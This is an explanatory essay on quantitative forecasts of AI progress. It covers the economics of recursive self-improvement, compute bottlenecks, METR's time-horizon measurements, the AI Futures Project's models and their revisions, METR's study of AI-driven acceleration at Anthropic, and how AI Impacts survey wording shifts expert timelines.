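Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and each later doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. The number of AI researchers doubles with each doubling of efficiency, so the next doublings take 9 months, then 6.75, and so on. Together they all take 48 months, so in theory efficiency becomes infinite after four years, though in practice some other resource would run out first. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the one before, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though AI does all the research.

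Davidson's estimate for software is slightly above the threshold at which progress accelerates. If doubling all past research doubles efficiency 1.25 times, each doubling of efficiency needs about 1.74 times as much research as the last and takes 13% less time. If the estimate is modestly too high, each doubling would instead take longer than the last.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* extends the condition to the period when people still do some of the research. It adds up the effects of a 1% rise in efficiency on further improvement, including those that come through more capable AI. Growth accelerates by itself if the effects total more than 1%. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the effect of past progress alone is well below 1%, so the rest would have to come from AI's help.

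The paper estimates that AI progress would accelerate by itself only if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The figure has been around 9% since coding agents launched, though it has been rising recently. The paper concludes that AI progress isn't accelerating by itself yet but could be soon. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and coding is probably the part of research where AI helps most, so the figure for research as a whole may be lower.

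AI could become much better at improving its own algorithms but not at most other work. A forecasting model that treats capability as a single number would then predict too early a date for AGI.

### Whether experiments run short of chips

An AI system doing research still has to test its ideas, and tests use chips. If a million AI researchers have to share the chips that a thousand people used before, most may spend their time waiting. Whether this prevents runaway progress depends on how well research labour can replace computing, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. The table shows how much research output rises when labour grows but computing doesn't, if the two start out equally important.

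| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 (easy to substitute) | 30 times | 2,550 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1, the amount of compute limits research output, however much labour is added. Progress could then accelerate explosively only if *φ* were greater than 1, in which case a constant human staff could have caused an explosion too. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a *φ* above 1 fairly implausible.

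One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing uses staff numbers, pay and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. The increase was large enough to give an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that labour and computing are easy to substitute for each other.

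The second estimate is based on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, rather than on raw computing. As models grew, the cost of each such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, but spending still shifted towards computing. This gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

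People who expect a compute bottleneck can argue that small experiments are often misleading and, for example, probably wouldn't have shown the Transformer's true advantage at large scale. If developers can trust only experiments near full scale, the number they can run depends on how many chips they have, and smarter researchers can do little to increase it.

The best reply is that good researchers need fewer large experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. AI might become better than people at these predictions, or at choosing which ideas to test. Whitfill and Wu assume that the benefit of extrapolating from small tests stays constant, so their second estimate doesn't allow for such improvement.

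Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle the argument, because they have only 27 observations and the companies don't publish how much computing they use for research. Based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. That assumption makes the number of near-full-size experiments the same every year, although the second estimate is supposed to measure how companies adjust that number.

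More recent work has not produced a better measurement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose nine authors include Whitfill and Wu, lists computing power for experiments among several possible bottlenecks. Tadepalli leaves this bottleneck out of his model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes an elasticity of exactly 1 and reports that the AI Futures Project's median is about 0.87.

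### Why the bottleneck may hardly change the date

The dispute is mostly about what happens if the supply of chips stays fixed. Before AGI, developers will probably keep adding chips. Thomas Kwa's model for METR shows how much difference this makes. It has only eight parameters and uses the simple bottleneck formula, with AI doing 25 to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026. Human labour and computing are both inputs that the user sets. Research output is proportional to

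(*L*/(1 − *f*))<sup>*α*</sup>*C*<sup>*ζ*</sup>,

where *L* is human labour and *C* is computing. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, *α* is only about 0.21. Automating 99% of tasks multiplies effective labour by 100, but it raises research output only by 100<sup>0.21</sup>, or about 2.6 times. Most of the increase in research output therefore comes from growth in computing.

The model's median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032, and a calculation without any feedback gives almost the same date. With middle values for the other inputs, going from 37.5% to 99% automation requires about 2 million times as much effective compute. Kwa's starting growth rates are 5-fold a year for software and 2.6-fold a year for computing, or 13-fold combined. At that pace, the increase takes 5.7 years and ends in late 2031. In the full model, AI's contribution to research roughly offsets diminishing returns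 and slower growth in computing after 2029.

Kwa found that the date depends mainly on how steeply returns diminish and how much extra effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. The relative importance of labour and computing has little effect, because both grow quickly. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. Progress could stall, he says, if growth in computing and staff slows around 2030 and developers find no new methods worth scaling up. Slower growth is quite likely, given the limits on chips and money. The model's inputs are educated guesses from about 15 hours of work, and he doubts that anyone can test it on earlier years, when AI did very little of the research.

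### GATE and the cost of getting there

Davidson and Kwa both set the growth rate of investment in advance, but in Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025), investment depends on what AI is expected to earn. The model has three parts. The first turns spending on chips and research into effective compute. The second turns effective compute into automation. Training determines which tasks AI can do, and the chips left for running it determine how many "digital workers" there are. The third part calculates economic output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

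An imaginary planner decides how much people consume and save, and divides the savings between chips, research and other capital. The planner tries to maximise the total value of present and future consumption. If automation will soon make everyone much richer, it may be worth giving up a lot of consumption now to get there sooner. In the model, however, factories and data centres cost more when they are added quickly. Energy, the heat from computing and a fixed resource such as land can also limit growth.

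Users of *GATE* can assume that people whose tasks AI takes over either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce for good. In the first case, wages could rise for a while, since people would be doing the scarce work that limits everything else. In the second, output could grow while many people earned no wages. Most real economies would presumably fall somewhere in between, which *GATE* doesn't model.

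Epoch AI built the model so that people could explore scenarios by changing its inputs. It can show what a set of assumptions would mean for investment, growth and the date of full automation, but the date is no more reliable than the assumptions. In the basic version, the planner knows the future perfectly, which probably makes investment too high. One optional setting makes investors uncertain about how much compute automation needs and has them learn as they go. Another makes the planner ignore some of the benefits that research brings to others.

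The model leaves out research outside AI, so it cannot predict how that research will affect productivity. It also leaves out shortages of data and new jobs that might appear as old ones disappear. It doesn't distinguish manual from mental work, so it can't show whether office workers or electricians will be easier to replace. Because a single planner makes all the decisions, the model's investment path shows what would be worth spending if the assumptions were right. Competing companies might spend much less, or much more if they were afraid of falling behind.

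## Models tied to the length of tasks AI can complete

Davidson's model and *GATE* both require a figure for the compute that full automation would take, which nobody can measure directly. The AI Futures Project estimates a similar figure from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which researchers can already measure. It uses METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

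### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing skilled people on software and research tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original set combined three collections because no single test suited both the weakest and strongest models. One collection had 66 short steps from programmers' work, each of which takes people between one and 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, had problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

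METR then gives AI models the same tasks and fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer:

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>).

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *h* is the 50% horizon. A larger *β* means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures give a *β* of about 0.58, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by 1.5. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. A 50% horizon of almost five hours therefore doesn't mean that a company can use the AI's work on tasks of that length without checking it.

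The estimates become less certain as models become too capable for the tasks to measure well. The upper limit of the estimate for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to a shortage of test data. In March 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, near the top of what METR's tasks can measure. METR warned that results at that level are noisy, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

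### From 16 hours to a year of work

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, which is 125 times 16 hours, or about seven doublings (log<sub>2</sub> 125 = 6.97). The table counts forward from March 2026. Its last column assumes that the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon stays the same as for Opus 4.5, which adds 3.4 doublings.

| Time for the horizon to double | 2,000 hours at 50% success | 2,000 hours at 80% success |
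|---|---|---|
| 89 days | November 2027 | September 2028 |
| Four months | July 2028 | September 2029 |
| Seven months | April 2030 | April 2032 |

METR calculated the 89-day figure in January 2026 from models released since 2024. Seven months is roughly its doubling time for 2019 to 2025, and four months is close to what the AI Futures forecasters have used since April 2026. Epoch AI tested whether progress has sped up by fitting several curves to past data and checking how well each predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including METR's horizon, and reasoning models seemed to be the cause. This favours the faster rates, although growth that has been fast for two years could still slow.

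An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon of Mythos Preview was 8 or 32 hours, every date in the table moves by one doubling time.

### Why the required length is a guess

Nobody has shown that an AI with a horizon of one work-year, a round number, could replace a company's programmers. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, cut his median estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that he did so because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His co-author Eli Lifland had used 125 years for the December 2025 model, according to a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog. Going from one year to 125 takes about seven doublings, which would take over two years if the horizon doubled every four months and about four years if it doubled every seven months.

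A requirement of 125 years is longer than anyone's career, so it makes sense only if METR's tasks are much easier than a company's own work of the same length. They may well be, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear measure of success, while a programmer at an AI company must handle vague requests, a huge existing codebase and colleagues who change their minds.

The writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that companies' own data show far shorter horizons in real work. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, partly supports him. It estimates that AI's horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies is a third to a half of its horizon on METR's tasks. But on large programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check, it estimates a horizon about 20 times as long as on METR's. By these ratios, a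 model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of about 5 to 8 hours on ordinary company work and about 320 hours on large, easily checked programming tasks.

A constant gap between METR's tasks and real work would change the forecasts only a little. If horizons in real work are a third as long as METR's, they reach any given length 1.6 doublings later, which is about six months if horizons double every four months. A widening gap would change the forecasts much more, because horizons in real work would then double more slowly than METR's. In Redwood's analysis, the gap for internal tasks doesn't seem to be growing quickly.

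METR's figures could also be too low. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that METR had tested models with simple software around them, and that better software could break a long project into parts and catch errors early. One of the forecasters replied that METR had since tried other set-ups and was more confident in its own set-up, but agreed that lowering the required horizon somewhat would be reasonable.

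Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder. They had used horizons anyway because they considered the trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate coding.

### The AI Futures Model by stage

The project became known for Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed story in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. The interviewer in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) notes that separate numerical forecasts accompanied the story. In December 2025 the project replaced these forecasts with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages.

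The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that a company would value more than its human software engineers. The model estimates how much effective compute this requires by relating METR's trend to growth in effective compute. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months while effective compute grows tenfold a year. Each doubling then requires 10<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 2.15, times as much effective compute. If an automated coder is seven doublings away, it requires about 215 times as much effective compute as the best current model.

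Extrapolating METR's trend directly to a date would assume that effective compute keeps growing at its past rate. The model instead sets its threshold in effective compute, so the forecast date can be earlier if AI speeds up research, or later if growth in chips and staff slows.

The second stage covers research judgement, which the forecasters call "research taste". An automated coder can write the software for any experiment, but somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running and interpret the results. Better judgement produces more progress from the same chips. As effective compute grows, the simulated AI's judgement improves until it matches that of the best human researchers. At that point, the AI counts as a superhuman AI researcher.

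In the third stage, AI does all the research. The model estimates how long it takes to reach AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, and then superintelligence. As in Davidson's model, progress speeds up or slows down depending on the returns to research effort.

The new model put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one did. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gave the new model's date for superintelligence as 2034 and quoted Kokotajlo's own forecast as "around 2030".

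### The argument about the curve

The older forecasts for *AI 2027* drew criticism for how they fitted curves to METR's data. Many of the simulations assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 4/0.1 = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then whether it starts at 16 hours or 16 seconds. The blogger titotal made this point in a long critique in 2025, arguing that the forecasts depended mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and that the data gave it little support. Lifland accepted some corrections but kept the accelerating curve as a possibility.

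The AI Futures Model allows for the same kind of curve, and the argument resumed under the December post, where a physicist objected that no finite machine can have an infinite horizon. His example was chess programs, which are far better than any grandmaster but can't solve infinitely long puzzles. He also thought a finite horizon would be enough, since an AI that reliably does ten years of uninterrupted programming has outdone a human career.

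Kokotajlo replied with a simple model of how performance rises with working time. Suppose a person starts a task with 0 points and gains 2 an hour, while an AI starts with 10 points because of its greater knowledge but gains only 1 an hour. The person catches up after 10 hours, so the AI is better at anything shorter. If the AI improves to 1.5 points an hour, the person needs 20 hours to catch up, and at 1.9 points, 100 hours. At 2 points the person never catches up. Steady improvement in the AI therefore makes its horizon grow faster and faster until it becomes infinite.

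The physicist answered that neither people nor AI improve in a straight line, since extra time helps less and less. Kokotajlo agreed but said the conclusion still holds if the lines are curved. He also accepted that steady exponential growth with a lower required time horizon is a reasonable alternative, and users can choose it in the model.

The table shows how much the choice affects when the 80% horizon reaches the required length. Both columns start from March 2026 with a doubling time of four months.

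| Required 80% horizon | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One work-year | September 2029 | June 2028 |
| 125 work-years | December 2031 | January 2029 |

The two requirements give dates more than two years apart with a steady exponential and seven months apart with the accelerating curve. A forecaster can therefore offset a very demanding requirement by assuming a steeper curve, and METR's data so far can't show whether either choice is right.

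### Coding uplift and revenue

Because of these problems, the forecasters added coding uplift and revenue in August 2026 as other ways of estimating what an automated coder needs. Each forecaster now weights these and the time horizon, and the model combines them.

They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. If the uplift is *u* today and would be *U* with an automated coder, and uplift minus 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is

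*d* × log<sub>2</sub>((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. These estimates imply 4.2 doublings over 21 months, ending in May 2028. The other rows of the table change one input at a time.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift with an automated coder | Date |
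|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |

The present uplift is the hardest input to agree on. The 4 comes from an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026, and the 1.04 is the low end of the 1.04 to 1.2 range found by a METR study. METR thinks its result is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Staff may overestimate their speed, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a true fourfold gain very unlikely. It takes the claim to mean that losing AI would hurt Anthropic as much as having its staff work at a quarter of their speed in everything, including meetings and thinking.

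Kwa (2026) tried to avoid self-reports by counting code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they did from 2021 to 2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, researchers' output more than doubled under every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and code written by AI could easily be longer than necessary.

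A steady bias matters less for the doubling time. In seven months, the average answer in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4, so uplift minus 1 rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3. This implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened it to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

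The revenue method assumes that customers pay more for more capable AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a company with an automated coder would earn 100 times what it earns today. Reaching that revenue would take two years at Anthropic's growth rate of about tenfold a year, or 3.3 years at fourfold. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic's share of the total rose. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it accounts for most of the industry's revenue.

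All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

### METR's study of Anthropic

In November 2026 the forecasters moved their dates again, mainly because of a METR study of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it didn't adequately support its claim that automated research posed very little catastrophic risk.

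The new study ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic gave METR data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staffing and the test scores of unreleased models, and METR interviewed about 15 people. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic refused a few requests it considered too sensitive.

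METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, but METR also included unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October.

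METR is confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Its best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the reasoning that METR was able to publish. A hiring spree or a single breakthrough might have started the speed-up but couldn't easily have kept it going for a year. The speed-up also began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

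Staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Staff also told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and doesn't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

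METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

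The published scores could also be consistent with a smaller speed-up. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he gets a speed-up factor of only about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were just the part Anthropic let it publish. He describes METR's reasoning fairly, but outsiders have to trust evidence they can't see. Rodriguez adds that the economist Karthik Tadepalli expected public data to cast doubt on METR's result but came away convinced.

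Another weakness is that Anthropic's earlier growth, the baseline for its speed-up, may have been unusually slow, as METR accepts. If that growth was only three quarters of the normal rate, doubling it would give 1.5 times the normal rate. The speed-up also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models. The index covers only tasks that are easy to check, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. METR thinks it could also have underestimated the speed-up, because some of the growth rates have risen again recently. It found no bottleneck likely to stop progress within a year, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study.

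A later statement from Anthropic gives METR's estimate some support. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company said it had crossed its own threshold for AI that lets it make two years of progress in one. It based this judgement partly on its expectations for its next models. Companies have legal reasons to be careful in such filings, but Anthropic was also trying to impress investors.

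### The November forecast

Lifland and his co-authors inferred from METR's study that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. A speed-up of 1.9 adds 0.9 to the normal pace, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which gives 1.7. The same calculation with Ord's figure would give only 1.3.

A 1.7-fold increase in the overall pace of progress is a much bigger change than a 1.7-fold increase in staff productivity, as Lifland and colleagues stress. In Kwa's model of AI research, software initially improves fivefold a year and computing grows 2.6-fold. If AI speeds up only software, software progress must be about 2.1 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. With middle values for the model's inputs, this would take about 36 times as much effective labour, or automation of 97% of research tasks. Anthropic's staff described nothing close to that, so either METR's estimate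 is too high or research labour matters much more than Kwa assumes.

The estimate is also hard to reconcile with earlier guesses about time horizons. *METR Time Horizons* predicted horizons of about six months in early 2028 and said this would probably be enough for AI companies to double the pace of their research. METR reported roughly a doubling at Anthropic in October 2026. If the horizon had grown tenfold a year from 16 hours in March, it would have been only about 60 hours by then.

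The forecasters tried several ways to turn the new evidence into a date for a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported staff uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
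| Davidson's simple model, if software progress alone can feed on itself | 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date, but filtering leaves it with a small and unusual set of simulations. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three forecasters', the model's probability of a speed-up this large was below 4%. The method also treats the 1.7 figure as certain. Suppose METR's method would produce such a figure 80% of the time if the speed-up were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. Someone who started at 4% should then raise the probability that it is real to only 14%. The forecasters decided instead that their model was probably wrong, and they haven't settled on the reason. When they also required the simulations to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved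 later.

They all settled on 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Zvi welcomed the shift to earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns that small changes in an accelerating trend can move the date a lot.

### How the authors' dates have moved

The table gives the median dates of the three main forecasters. A dash means that there is no comparable published date for that person.

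| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | Early 2030s | – | – |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – | Model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – | Data and judgement |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 | Mostly model |
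| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 | – | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 | Data and judgement |

According to a note its authors later added to *AI 2027*, 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were already later. In the December update, Kokotajlo moved from a forecast of 2028 for AGI to one of late 2029 for an automated coder. AGI is the harder milestone, so his timeline lengthened by more than the difference between those dates. In the new model, AI provided less help before coding was fully automated. One forecaster admitted that his intuition differed from the model's results and that he was mostly following the model.

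In April the forecasters added METR's results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and switched to the newer version of METR's tests. They also shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also used his judgement to lower the required horizon from three years to one. This removes 1.6 doublings, which accounts for about six months of the year and a half by which his median moved.

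The August update changed the method more than the evidence, and it reported dates only slightly earlier than before. The date for an automated coder was still very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance of one by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Kokotajlo's corresponding dates were January 2027 and April 2030. In November, by contrast, evidence from a single study of one company moved Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher by about three years.

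The group estimates a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In making this estimate, it assumes that this milestone would come soon after a superhuman AI researcher.

### Slower growth in compute

Extending METR's trend assumes that its causes, including rapid growth in compute, will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a 2025 study co-written by a METR researcher, examines how slower growth in compute would affect AI's ability to work autonomously (METR, 2025). It assumes that better algorithms come from research that needs compute. If so, algorithmic progress slows when growth in compute does, and the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than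 a simple extension of the trend suggests.

A smaller example shows the same effect. If growth in training compute drops from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year, its growth rate on a logarithmic scale falls by 43%, and the horizon's doubling time lengthens from four months to seven. If this slowdown began in March 2026, the 50% horizon would reach 2,000 hours in April 2030 instead of July 2028.

A later slowdown delays forecasts more when they require a longer horizon. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months until the start of 2029, and limits on chips and money then slow it to doubling every seven months, an 80% horizon of one work-year arrives in March 2030, six months later than without the slowdown. An 80% horizon of 125 work-years arrives in spring 2034, more than two years later than without it. Forecasts that assume an automated coder needs a very long horizon therefore depend much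 more on the supply of chips after 2028.

The seven-year delay depends on the assumption that AI can't keep speeding up algorithmic progress without more compute. METR's study of Anthropic is evidence against a strict link between compute and algorithmic progress, since the company's progress seems to have sped up without faster growth in training compute. A weaker link is still possible, because Anthropic's compute grew throughout the study, and nobody has yet seen how much AI researchers can achieve when that growth slows.

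## How the estimates compare with expert surveys

When AI Impacts last surveyed AI researchers, their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2042, 15 years after the AI Futures forecasters' date for a superhuman AI researcher. Some gap makes sense because HLMI is a much harder milestone. But survey dates also depend heavily on how questions are worded, which AI Impacts has measured by asking different people about nearly the same thing in different ways.

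### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The 2022 survey went to people who had recently published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the later ones added three more conferences and a journal. Grace and colleagues found that the extra venues made no notable difference to opinions.

The response rate has fallen since the first survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted in 2016 replied, or 21%. For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%, according to Portfolio. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

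If the 90% who did not answer the email hold different views from respondents, the survey result could be badly off. For example, if respondents on average give HLMI a 50% chance by some year and nonrespondents would have given 30%, the average for the whole group would be 32%. Nobody knows whether nonrespondents expect HLMI sooner or later than respondents.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

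AI Impacts asks half of its respondents how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks the other half for the chance that HLMI will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. If people had firm beliefs about the date, both groups would describe roughly the same probability curve.

The survey's two question formats produced very different forecasts. In the raw 2023 answers, which Adamczewski tabulated, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put the 50% date 20 years away, at the median. Those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities gave a median chance of only 30% within 20 years, and 50% within 40.

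The difference remains after AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. With fixed probabilities, the average reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040. With fixed years, it took 34 years, until 2057. The published date of 2047 gives the two versions equal weight. Fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate. One possible reason is that a person who has to name a date for a 90% chance can't easily say that HLMI may never arrive, while a person with fixed years can give low probabilities.

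The way AI Impacts combines the answers also affects the combined result, though some steps affect it less than they seem to. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points, but this curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it often can't match all three. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he used curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined result hardly changed.

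Averaging has a larger effect because researchers disagree so much. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, the answers cluster near zero and near 100%, so the average is far from almost everyone's answer. Adamczewski instead used the median probability for each year, though he had very little confidence that this was better.

### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts also asks a smaller group when full automation of labour will arrive. This question covers every occupation, while the HLMI question covers every task. The two forecast dates have been more than 50 years apart in every survey, although they should be close together.

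| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation of labour, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in 2022, which was the original figure. AI Impacts later changed its code and cleaned the data better, which moved the date to 2060.)

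Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the gap. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The word "occupations" may also make people think of physical work more than "tasks" does.

The order of the questions may matter as well. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particularly difficult job could easily lead them to give a later date. In 2023, respondents most often named occupations in computing and mathematics (91 mentions), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56).

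In the 2023 survey, the answers about specific tasks fit the HLMI date much better than the later date for full automation. According to the summary of results, researchers expected AI to be able to do 35 of 39 tasks within ten years, although the detailed list has six that take longer. They expected it to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19, and solve a famous open problem in mathematics in 27. The list leaves out a great deal, but if some kind of work really won't be automated until 2116, it is odd that no task on it came close to the 93 years researchers gave for full automation.

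Adamczewski thinks a summary should combine the two questions, since picking one allows selective reporting and the press has mostly picked HLMI. His combined curve, which also uses the middle respondent instead of the average, gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Analysts can therefore draw a headline date of 2040, 2047, 2057, 2073 or 2116 from the 2023 survey, depending on which answers they use and how they combine them.

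### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel of people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) set out to map the views of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel also includes policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute asked them about AGI in its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

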